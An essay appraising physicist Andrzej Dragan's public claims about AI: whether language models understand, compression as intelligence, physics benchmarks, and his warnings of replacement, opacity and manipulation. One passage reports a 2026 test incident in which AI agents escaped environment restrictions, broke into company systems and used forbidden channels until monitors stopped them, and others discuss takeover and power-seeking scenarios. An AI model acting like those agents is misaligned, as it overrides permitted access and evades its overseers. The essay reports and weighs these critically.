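# Andrzej Dragan on artificial intelligence in the Imponderabilia podcast

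## Who is Andrzej Dragan, and what is the record of his Imponderabilia conversations?

Andrzej Dragan is a Polish theoretical physicist who speaks and writes about artificial intelligence for a general audience. He is also known as a photographer and film-maker. He has been a guest on Imponderabilia, a Polish podcast of long interviews hosted by the YouTuber Karol Paciorek. In October 2025 he published *Quo vAIdis*, a book setting out his views on AI.

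### Physics, photographs and film

Dragan took a doctorate in quantum physics in 2005, according to *Andrzej Dragan*, SHOWstudio's short profile of him as a photographer. His habilitation, the higher degree that follows a doctorate in Polish universities, was on relativistic quantum information, according to *Pułapka na ludzi myślących*, Borek's review of Dragan's 2019 physics book *Kwantechizm*. The field studies how quantum systems and the information they carry behave when observers accelerate or gravity is strong. On his University of Warsaw page, *prof. dr hab. Andrzej Dragan*, he writes, "I do anything quantum & relativistic".

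He leads a research group in this area. A CV from Politechnika Śląska (2024), the Silesian University of Technology, lists him as a professor at both the University of Warsaw and the National University of Singapore. The Singapore post appears to be a visiting one, since Centre for Quantum Technologies' *Andrzej Dragan* gives his title as Visiting Research Associate Professor. Before that he held a scholarship at Oxford and worked at Imperial College London and the University of Nottingham. According to the CV, he has written 60 scientific papers and won prizes from the European Science Foundation and the Foundation for Polish Science, among others.

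His most disputed work concerns observers who move faster than light. In 2020 he and Artur Ekert, one of the inventors of quantum cryptography, published "Quantum principle of relativity". They require the laws of physics to look the same to all observers in uniform motion, in a simplified world with one dimension of space and one of time. This allows two families of equations for converting one observer's measurements into another's. The textbook family contains the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the relative speed of the observers and c is the speed of light, and it works only when v is below c. The other contains 1/√(v²/c² − 1) and works only when v is above c. Physicists normally discard the second family, but Dragan and Ekert keep it. Two observers can then disagree about which end of a faster-than-light signal came first, so an emission that has a prior cause for one of them may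 have none for the other. Dragan and Ekert conclude that the randomness of quantum mechanics, which textbooks simply assume, may come from relativity.

Other physicists objected. In June 2026, in *AMA Andrzej Dragan zapraszam do zadawania pytań*, a question-and-answer session on the Polish link-sharing site Wykop, Dragan counted five papers on the idea so far and four or five critical comments on the first. He wrote that none of the criticisms had convinced him and his co-authors, but that he found the discussion interesting and thought the situation healthy for an unexpected proposal.

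Dragan took up photography in 2003. Bochenek (2013), in *Andrzej Dragan*, a profile on the Polish culture site Culture.pl updated in 2020, describes portraits that bring out scars, wrinkles and protruding bones, often in exaggerated perspective. Photographers call his processing style the "Dragan effect", and hundreds of online tutorials teach it. The British magazine *Digital Camera* named him Photographer of the Year. He later turned to film, where he also drew on physics. *Hierarchy Lost*, which he wrote and directed, is about a man who discovers a theory of everything, and another short takes its title from time dilation. In interviews he has insisted that he is a physicist above all and that the rest is a hobby that might bore him at any moment.

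### The AI book

The title *Quo vAIdis* inserts "AI" into the Latin for "where are you going?", familiar in Poland as the title of Henryk Sienkiewicz's novel. The Kraków publisher Otwarte released the book. The Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit previewed one of Dragan's talks in *Always the provocateur, prof. Dragan uncompromisingly tears down our illusions*, which lists the talk's themes: whether AI programs reason or only imitate reasoning, whether data compression can measure intelligence, how little people understand the systems they build, and how social media algorithms manipulate their users. The list is useful, but the organisers' praise for his "immense rigor" is weak evidence because they were advertising their own keynote speaker.

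The book got a cooler reception in *Quo vAIdis* (2025), published by the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI), the country's association of computing professionals. The reviewer picked it up just after watching Dragan on television, and had found him pretentious and the interviewer far too reverent. The reviewer's first thought was that speaking loudly, fast and with great confidence does not make a person right. The reviewer was reluctant to open the book, but did so out of a belief, stated jokingly, that physicists are the cleverest people in the world, even cleverer than computer scientists.

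### What a large language model is

Much of what Dragan argues about concerns large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Once trained, they can answer questions, write and carry out tasks. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of multiplication and simple nonlinear functions, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The multipliers, called parameters, usually number in the billions. They start out random, and training adjusts them. For example, the model might have to predict the last word of "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", treated here as one token. The penalty for its guess is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to "Warsaw". This is about 0.1 if p was 0.9, and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. Training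 uses calculus to find which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The scores may come from human raters or from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. No one at any stage writes down the rules by which the model gets from a question to an answer. Any such rules are spread across the parameters, and interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model, has so far recovered only some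 of them. Dragan is referring to this gap in knowledge when he tells audiences that humanity has built something it does not understand.

### What physics lends to his claims

None of Dragan's research listed on the Centre for Quantum Technologies page is about AI. The titles concern time dilation, the order of events in quantum theory and the effect of acceleration on entanglement. He says he was active before 2000 in the Amiga demoscene, whose hobbyists made short audiovisual programs to show off what a home computer could do. That suggests little more than an early ease with computers.

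Dragan's background in physics prepares him to follow technical papers on how language models work, because the models run on linear algebra, calculus and probability, which a theoretical physicist uses every day. Physicists are also used to probing systems whose workings they cannot see, and some have contributed a great deal to AI. John Hopfield, for example, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. But Hopfield's authority comes from having done that work. A physics professorship alone is little evidence that someone is right about whether a program understands what it writes, which depends partly on what "understanding" means and partly on experiments with the models themselves. It is even less evidence that someone is right about what AI will do to politics or to people's minds. On these questions Dragan is a mathematically able outsider, and the strength of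 his claims depends on the evidence he gives for them.

When Dragan proposed his faster-than-light observers, specialists published comments and he and Ekert wrote formal replies, so a reader can follow the dispute line by line. A long podcast has no such procedure. A guest can make dozens of claims in an evening, and nobody in the room will check them unless the host knows the field.

### Imponderabilia and the missing episode list

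Paciorek came to podcasting from YouTube. Radio and Podcast's *Co ogląda Karol Paciorek?* (2021), an episode listing from November 2021, describes him as the creator of the Imponderabilia channel and co-creator of *Lekko Stronniczy* ("Slightly Biased"). LOT's *Imponderabilia* (2023), listed in the Polish airline's in-flight catalogue, is a conversation of three hours and ten minutes with Karolina Pielesiak about her career. She had co-created a YouTube channel and was trying to make music. So the programme is not a science show, and its guests have time to discuss their whole careers. Dragan could have discussed relativity, portrait photography and film as well as AI, and even a confirmed running time would not show how much of an episode covered each subject.

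No known episode listing, transcript or press report establishes how many times Dragan appeared on Imponderabilia, when, under what titles, for how long, or how much of each conversation dealt with AI. None of his statements about AI can therefore be assigned to a particular episode. His book and his interviews elsewhere are good evidence of what he thinks, but they cannot establish what he told Paciorek.

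Dragan has talked about AI with several hosts, and the conversations are easy to mix up. One video is titled "Hodujemy gatunek, który będzie dominował nad nami intelektem" ("We are breeding a species that will dominate us intellectually"). The channel behind it has not been identified, so it can't yet be listed as an Imponderabilia episode. Dragan's discussion of AI with the journalist Krzysztof Stanowski and the programmer Tomasz Czajka was a separate appearance.

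Dragan also debated the writer Jacek Dukaj on the channel mk_thisisit, under the title "The End of Man". The available account is a machine-made summary on TubeGraph, which is enough to show that the debate took place but not to establish anyone's exact words. According to the summary, Dukaj argued that evolution of the kind seen in animals has in effect ended for humans because culture and technology now exert more pressure on them than nature does. A viewer who half remembers the debate could easily attribute this thesis to Dragan.

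New interviews may be slow to supply what is missing from the record. When Dragan announced his question-and-answer session on Wykop in June 2026, he wrote that he had for some time been trying to limit his public presence and was making an exception for the site's users. One user wished him further success in popularising science, and he replied that he was leaving that to his colleagues, having already talked more than enough. He told another that he was working on an album of his old portraits and on a paper with a student about detecting quantum entanglement across the event horizon of a black hole, an area of physics he said he had so far managed to avoid learning.

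## Does Dragan think AI understands, and does his argument hold?

Dragan appears to think that at least the newest AI models understand. No Imponderabilia transcript was available, so his argument here comes from a reviewer's and an event organiser's descriptions of *Quo vAIdis*.

### The argument of the book

In the foreword, Dragan asks whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence. According to PTI's *Lektury obowiązkowe*, a review by Janusz Zalewski, the first chapter describes a program that Dragan wrote when he was young, which evolved a clever behaviour that had not occurred to him. Dragan then discusses ChatGPT and how people could fool it. This leads to his main question, whether a language model only retrieves ready answers from its training data, like a parrot, or can solve problems that are not in the data.

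The parrot comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a model strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. The label implies both that a model can only recombine its training data and that the words mean nothing to it. Experiments can test the claim about ability fairly directly, but the claim about meaning is much harder to test.

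Dragan mostly addresses ability. He uses experiments to argue that the quality of an AI system depends on how well it recognises analogies, because these let it handle problems whose exact wording it has never seen. He connects this with compression, which means using patterns in data to store it in fewer bits. His example is Copernicus, who used the same observations as earlier astronomers but described the planets' motions much more simply. Historians would quibble with this example, because Copernicus kept circular orbits and needed many small corrections, and the big simplification came with Kepler's ellipses. According to the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit, Dragan concludes that compression can measure intelligence, which he treats as the ability to find deep patterns and analogies that are not obvious. Creativity would then need no separate explanation, because it would consist of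 finding an analogy that nobody had noticed.

Dragan's confident manner on television put Zalewski off, but that impression began to fade a few pages into the book. Zalewski has read many books on AI, and he calls Dragan's explanations unprecedentedly precise and the book a gem. He also complains that it has no references, and says he would throw out any student who brought him an unreferenced draft, whatever its content. The missing references matter more than Dragan's manner because his point about analogies rests on experiments that readers cannot easily look up.

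### Chess

Dragan also points out that programmers who may not know how to play chess can build a program that beats grandmasters. This shows that a program can outperform the people who wrote it. Programmers can supply the rules, a way of searching through possible moves and a procedure for learning which positions tend to win. DeepMind's AlphaZero started in 2017 with little more than that, played millions of games against itself and overtook the best chess engine of the day.

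But the parrot objection is that a language model echoes the millions of people who wrote its training text, many of them experts, rather than its programmers. AlphaZero doesn't answer that objection, because it had no human games to echo. Great skill also doesn't show that a program understands meaning, since a pocket calculator is better at long division than its designers. The chess example shows that a program can be more skilled than its makers, but Dragan needs the argument from compression to show that it understands.

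### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Suppose a sender and a receiver run the same program for predicting text. The better the program predicts the next letter, the less the sender has to transmit. A letter predicted with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a letter predicted with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit. If the program treats 26 letters and the space as equally likely, each symbol takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. A "w" after "Warsa", predicted with probability 0.95, takes only about 0.07 bits.

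Arithmetic coding uses very nearly this many bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible letter, each as wide as that letter's probability. "A" has probability 0.45 and gets the slice from 0 to 0.45. The encoder then divides that slice in the same way, and "I", which has probability 0.6 after "A", gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. This part is 0.27 wide, which is the probability of "AI". After the last letter, the encoder sends a number inside the final slice, which takes about −log₂ of the slice's width in bits. The receiver runs the same model and recovers the letters from the slices that contain the number.

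Developers train language models with the penalty −ln p, which is the same quantity in different units. Dividing it by ln 2, about 0.69, converts it to bits. Training a model to predict text therefore trains it to compress text, even if nobody uses it to shrink files.

### The Hutter Prize

Dragan draws on the Hutter Prize, a contest that the AI researcher Marcus Hutter launched in 2006. *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* requires entrants to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, so that a program can restore it exactly. The score is the size of the compressor plus the size of a self-extracting archive. The programs may use 10 GB of memory and about 49 hours on one core of the test laptop, but no outside data or graphics processor. An entrant who beats the record by 2% receives 2% of €500,000, and improvements below 1% earn nothing. Kaido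 Orav and Byron Knoll set the listed record of 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original, in September 2024 and won €7,950.

The program's length counts towards the total, so an entrant can't cheat by storing the file in the program. If M is a model of the data X, the total length is L(M) + log₂(1/P(X|M)), where L(M) is the length of the model and P(X|M) is the probability it gives to the data. A program that contains the whole file can give it probability 1, which makes the second term zero, but L(M) is then as long as the file. A program with no information about the data can be short, but it doesn't compress the file. To win, an entrant has to find regularities that take less space to state than they save. Because memorising alone doesn't reduce the total, compression is a better answer to the parrot objection than it may seem.

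Hutter gives the example of a thousand digits beginning 14159. Someone who recognises them as the decimals of π can replace them with a short program and predict as many more as they like. Without seeing the pattern, they would have to store every digit, at about 3.3 bits each, and could not predict the next one.

### Does good compression require understanding?

Some compression requires no understanding. The common file compressor gzip replaces a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy and gives frequent symbols short codes. These two steps alone reduce enwik9 to 32.3% of its size, and the method works just as well on text in a language its programmer cannot read.

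Hutter replies that such easy savings run out. In the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, he takes a passage about web documents and removes twelve words. Pattern matching recovers a few, such as "HTML" and "XML" before "documents". A reader of English can also supply "two" by counting the kinds of reference the passage then lists. An expert in markup languages can guess that the first missing word is "SGML". The more a reader understands, the more text Hutter can delete without loss. He thinks a program that restores the text as well as a person does should count as having the same understanding.

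This establishes that understanding helps with compression. Dragan needs the converse, that nothing can compress very well without understanding, and the contest's record of 0.89 bits per character seems to count against this. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text, and Hutter uses his estimates to give a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for human text. The winning program is already within that range, though it only has to reproduce one file. The comparison is rough, because about a quarter of enwik9 consists of links, tables and other markup. Still, it is hard to believe that the program understands Wikipedia about as well as a human reader does.

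*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on gwern.net, likens the winning entries to the demoscene, the hobby Dragan took part in before 2000, because they depend on extreme low-level optimisation. According to the essay, the theory behind the contest is sound, but the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years because its rules count the program's size. A model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text makes up for its added size only after about 800 terabytes of text, and enwik9 is a single gigabyte. Hutter allows neural networks that start untrained and learn as they go, since the decompressor can repeat the learning and only the code counts, but he says the huge ones are too slow for enwik9. The contest therefore leaves out the systems that Dragan's argument is about.

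### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues tested such systems in 2023, with models that are now long out of date. They took Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on text, and used its predictions for arithmetic coding without training it further. They gave it a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. For comparison, they ran the same data through standard compressors and a small model they had trained only on Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

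| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, designed for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla's score on Wikipedia is weak evidence against the parrot objection, because its training text included Wikipedia. The image and speech columns are more interesting, because there Chinchilla beat the specialised formats on material it had almost certainly never seen. It must have picked up the patterns from the beginning of each piece. The small model made the images and speech more than twice as large. None of these percentages includes the model itself, which takes up about 140 GB. Including it raises Chinchilla's Wikipedia score from 8.3% to 14,008%.

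The result for sound has not held up well. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) repeated the method on a wider range of recordings, and FLAC compressed better in nearly every case. On one set of 8-bit bird recordings, FLAC shrank the files about sixfold and the language model about fourfold. The language model was clearly better on 8-bit speech, but increasing its size from 7 to 13 billion parameters barely helped and often made the results worse. Text-trained models can thus transfer some skill to unfamiliar data, as Dragan's point about analogies would suggest, but over a narrower range than the 2023 experiment implied.

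### Tests in Dragan's own field

Physics problems are a more direct test of ability than file sizes. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI failed to solve most of its research-level problems and that the models of the day were of limited use to researchers. By October 2026, models were doing much better. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five systems, GLM 5.3, got 21.

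Most of the problems were variations on published calculations, changed enough that the published answers didn't help. One was to calculate the Page time, a quantity from the study of black holes and information, in a four-dimensional spacetime, when the published calculation was for five dimensions. This required adapting the equations, writing a program to solve them and taking care at the points where they break down. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day. Astra made the change correctly, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas, the mistake one would expect from a model that only parrots published work.

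Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found the errors were in the experts' own solutions. A system that only repeated what specialists say would be unlikely to correct them on unpublished problems. However, some contributors had used AI tools on their solutions, so a leak is possible.

The models still rely heavily on memory. Without web search, Astra solved 46 problems, including some that a person could not attempt without looking up the literature. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of published physics. People who call the models parrots are therefore right that they store an enormous amount of human work, but wrong that they can only repeat or shuffle it. On ability, the 2026 results support Dragan's claim that the newest models do much more than statistically manipulate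 large data sets.

They give less support to the claim about meaning. If understanding a method means being able to apply it correctly to a new case, Astra understands a great deal of physics. But more correct answers will not persuade someone who thinks understanding also requires experience, or contact with the things words refer to. Hutter argues that such contact is unnecessary because enough text fixes what words mean through their relations to one another. He cites the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller, but she could touch and smell things she read about, so her case does not show that text alone is enough.

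It is also less clear that AI can be creative than that it can calculate. Chandra and colleagues say that AI has solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, but has not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on its own. In their experience, when a problem proves too hard, AI agents are poor at switching to a simpler one that is equally interesting. When asked to propose new problems, the agents dwell on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues could not quantify these impressions, and they do not predict whether future systems will have better taste.

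## What dangers does Dragan see, and have his views changed?

Three warnings recur in accounts of Dragan's views: people are creating something that will surpass them intellectually, its makers do not understand how it works, and algorithms already manipulate people through social media. Without an Imponderabilia transcript, it is impossible to show that he gave Paciorek any of these warnings, or that he attached a date, a probability or a remedy to them. These accounts are descriptions of *Quo vAIdis* and the summaries of his debate with Jacek Dukaj on TubeGraph, and the summaries often leave it unclear who was speaking.

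### Surpassing people and replacing them

According to TubeGraph, Dragan predicted in the debate that artificial minds would replace humans. He argued that travelling far into space is harder than building AI, so people will learn to copy the brain in silicon first, and there may be no biological humans left to send by the time anyone can set off for the stars. He added that species usually go extinct.

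The idea that machines could surpass people is consistent with physics. The economist Jakub Growiec (2025), in *Najlepszy z możliwych światów* ("The Best of All Possible Worlds"), quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that no physical law stops particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. Dragan's definition of intelligence as compression also allows for this, because it sets no limit at the human level, though neither point helps predict when it might happen.

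The remark about extinction does little to show that humans will be replaced soon. Nearly all species that ever lived have died out, but a typical mammal species lasts something like a million years. If the risk were constant over that time, the chance of extinction in any one century would be about 100/1,000,000, or one in 10,000. The case for humans being replaced soon therefore has to rest on what is special about AI rather than on the history of other species.

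Being more intelligent than people is also different from being in charge of them. The title of one video interview with Dragan blurs this distinction by referring to a species that will "dominate us intellectually", though the phrase may be the channel's rather than his. A chess program outplays every human but has no aims outside chess. To take over, an AI system would need a goal that controlling people would serve, and the means to control them, such as access to computers, money or people willing to act for it.

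The usual reply is that a system with no wish to rule could still seek power as a step towards a harmless goal, because almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. This is a serious argument, but it applies to systems that pursue goals over long periods and in many situations. Intelligence as Dragan defines it does not imply that, since a program could compress Wikipedia extremely well without pursuing any goal.

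Evidence about the means is easier to find. naTemat's *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?* ("Will AI take control of the world?"), a September 2026 interview with the mathematician Marcin Marciniak, describes an incident from July of that year. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions on their environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also communicated through forbidden channels and went beyond their assigned tasks. They stopped only after monitoring systems detected the activity and the security team intervened. Marciniak comments that the agents exceeded expectations but did not take control, and that people could still shut them down, though not always immediately. The incident shows that agents can acquire means nobody meant them to have,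 but not that they wanted power, and the tests ran with reduced safeguards.

In *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2022), an essay published before ChatGPT came out, Dukaj describes how people could lose control without any machine seeking it. The AI in his essay is neither malicious nor a tool of tyrants, and people have good reason to hand it one decision after another because its decisions are more rational, effective and profitable than theirs. If they let it optimise everything for their well-being, they end up with no agency of their own. Dukaj asks whether anyone will mind in two or three generations. In *On visions of a good future for humanity* (January 2026), Growiec considers a mixed case where the loss of control is partial and voluntary at first, then suddenly becomes permanent and coercive.

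People can hand over a decision and later take it back, as a company does when it changes accountants. In Dukaj's scenario, the important question is whether people can still judge the results and manage without the system. TubeGraph's summary of the debate includes a related argument, though it doesn't make clear which man made it. According to this argument, AI may start as a tool, but this arrangement is not an equilibrium, and a disturbance could quickly leave AI controlling people. In physics, a ball at the bottom of a bowl is in stable equilibrium because it returns after a small push, whereas a ball balanced on top of a hill rolls away. The argument assumes that human control is like the ball on the hill. But laws, access limits and competing systems might counteract a disturbance, and the summary doesn't explain why they would fail.

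### Building what nobody understands

The second warning, which the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit presents as a paradox, is that humanity has learned to create advanced AI but fundamentally does not understand how it works. The reasoning is that training, not a programmer, sets a model's parameters. Growiec goes further and says that experts agree nobody understands exactly what happens inside such models, and that nobody can control those processes.

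Dragan's own example of a surprising program is a weaker case. The program he wrote in his youth used a trick he had not thought of, but he could presumably have traced what it did and worked out why the trick succeeded. Even short programs often behave in surprising ways. Reading a large language model's parameters one by one explains almost nothing, so our ignorance of how it works is of a different and more serious kind.

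The best objection is that "understand" can mean several things. Engineers know every arithmetic operation a model performs and can repeat it exactly. They can also learn a great deal by testing, as doctors did with aspirin, which they prescribed for some 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. But they mostly lack an explanation, in terms a person can follow, of why a model gave a particular answer and what it would do in a new situation.

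Researchers have pieces of such an account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. They found that it had candidate words for the final rhyme, including "rabbit", before it began the second line. When they suppressed the internal signal for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", which showed that the signal was part of the mechanism. But their method gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

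The missing explanations matter for safety because without them developers have to judge from tests how a model will behave in new situations. A patient can take aspirin safely because its effects in one body are a good guide to its effects in the next. But tests are a poor guide to what a model will do for users if it behaves well in the situations it was trained on and differently elsewhere. So Dragan's warning holds up well, provided "do not understand" means that the knowledge is too patchy to rely on, rather than absent.

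### Manipulation through social media

Dragan's third and boldest warning, as paraphrased by the organisers of the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit, is that algorithms already understand human psychology better than people do and effortlessly manipulate people's behaviour through social media. The word "effortlessly" may well be the organisers' own.

A social media feed can influence people without anything like a theory of psychology. For each post, a program estimates the probability that a given user will like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a comment for 10. A photograph of a friend's dog, with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post insulting the user's political party,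 with a 5% chance of a like and an 8% chance of an angry comment, scores 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85 and goes to the top. This can happen even if nobody designed the program to make users angry, because it has learned which posts get comments and the company has given comments a high weight.

The word "manipulate" is ambiguous here. If it requires an intention to bypass someone's judgement, the program has no such intention, and the responsibility lies with the people who choose the weights. If it only means steering behaviour in ways users don't notice, it describes the program, but it also describes the layout of a supermarket. Experiments can measure how large the effect is.

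In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues measured this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They had 1,256 users install a browser extension that moved hostile political posts up or down in their feeds for ten days. This shifted users' feelings towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. So the order of posts changes attitudes within days, but the change in any one person is small.

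Chatbots can also influence people through conversation, but the evidence there counts against part of what the organisers attribute to Dragan. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues report experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to personal information about the listener made much less difference. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

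The systems seem to have persuaded people mainly by quickly producing a lot of relevant-sounding information, some of it false. If they had relied on understanding each person's psychology, tailoring would probably have mattered most. Persuasion without tailoring is still a danger, and perhaps a greater one, because it needs no data about the target. But the participants had agreed to a conversation, while someone scrolling through a feed can move on. Dragan is right that algorithms influence people, and small shifts across millions of users could matter in a close election. The experiments do not support the idea that this influence is effortless, or that algorithms know people better than people know themselves.

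### Are the warnings marketing?

Marciniak, dean of mathematics, physics and informatics at the University of Gdańsk, suspects that many warnings about AI are advertising. In naTemat he says the warnings usually appear when a company is about to release a new model, and that a sceptic should ask whether this is chance or a clever campaign. He does not deny that the models are capable or that they could be dangerous. In November 2026 Interia Biznes' *Zagłada ludzkości czy marketingowy chwyt?* ("The end of humanity or a marketing ploy?") reported that other experts had the same suspicion.

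This objection applies to warnings from companies that sell AI, not to Dragan, who has no model to launch. He does have a book to sell, and the conference organisers have tickets to sell, which is a reason to discount their strong language. The timing is poor evidence even against the companies, because they now release models so often that almost any warning will fall close to a launch. Marciniak would need to show that warnings become more frequent just before launches. Even then, a self-interested warning can be true. Marciniak's own account of the July incident gives some grounds for concern that do not depend on anyone's motives.

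### Comparing his statements over time

The Imponderabilia conversations can't be put in order, so any comparison has to use his statements elsewhere. The debate with Dukaj seems to be the earliest. TubeGraph gives no date for it, but one speaker mentions the recent approval of a gene therapy for sickle cell anaemia. British and American regulators approved the first such therapies in November and December 2023, so the debate probably took place that winter or soon after. *Quo vAIdis* followed in October 2025, and the Wykop session in June 2026.

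Dragan's definition of intelligence looks the same in the debate and the book. In the debate, TubeGraph reports, Dukaj defined intelligence as operations on symbols and illustrated it with the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Dragan called it nonsense to say that the room is intelligent. For him intelligence was the ability to see analogies, or more precisely to compress data, and it had nothing to do with consciousness or emotion. The book again describes intelligence in terms of analogies and compression. PTI reports that Dragan also tries to convince readers that the models of 2025 do far more than manipulate statistics. Those models did not exist at the time of the debate, so this is a judgement about new evidence and doesn't suggest that he changed his mind.

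The dangers do look different. The summaries of the debate stress the replacement of humans, while the account of the book stresses opaque systems and manipulation. This is at most a change of emphasis, and it could easily come from the people and programs that did the summarising. The PTI review mentions no dangers, but the reviewer was mainly interested in how well Dragan explains the technology, so the book may still contain warnings.

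There is very little to compare on timing. In the debate, Dragan predicted that copying the brain would come before distant space travel, but he gave no year for either. The debate also included a forecast that AI would be improving itself exponentially within two or three years, but according to TubeGraph, Dukaj was citing other people and called the forecast very optimistic.

There is also no record of Dragan proposing a remedy. According to TubeGraph, he describes himself as "irresponsible" and says that he is driven by curiosity about physics and has no interest in the good of humanity. He may have been joking, or provoking Dukaj. The Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit likewise says that he doesn't moralise in the book. Zalewski recalls him asking on television for money for his colleagues' research, but doesn't connect the request with any danger from AI.

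The Wykop session adds nothing on these questions. In the known answers from its first hour, Dragan discusses his physics, photography and plans. His remark on Wykop that he was trying to limit his public presence is not evidence that his views on AI have changed, since he could hold the same views while saying less about them.
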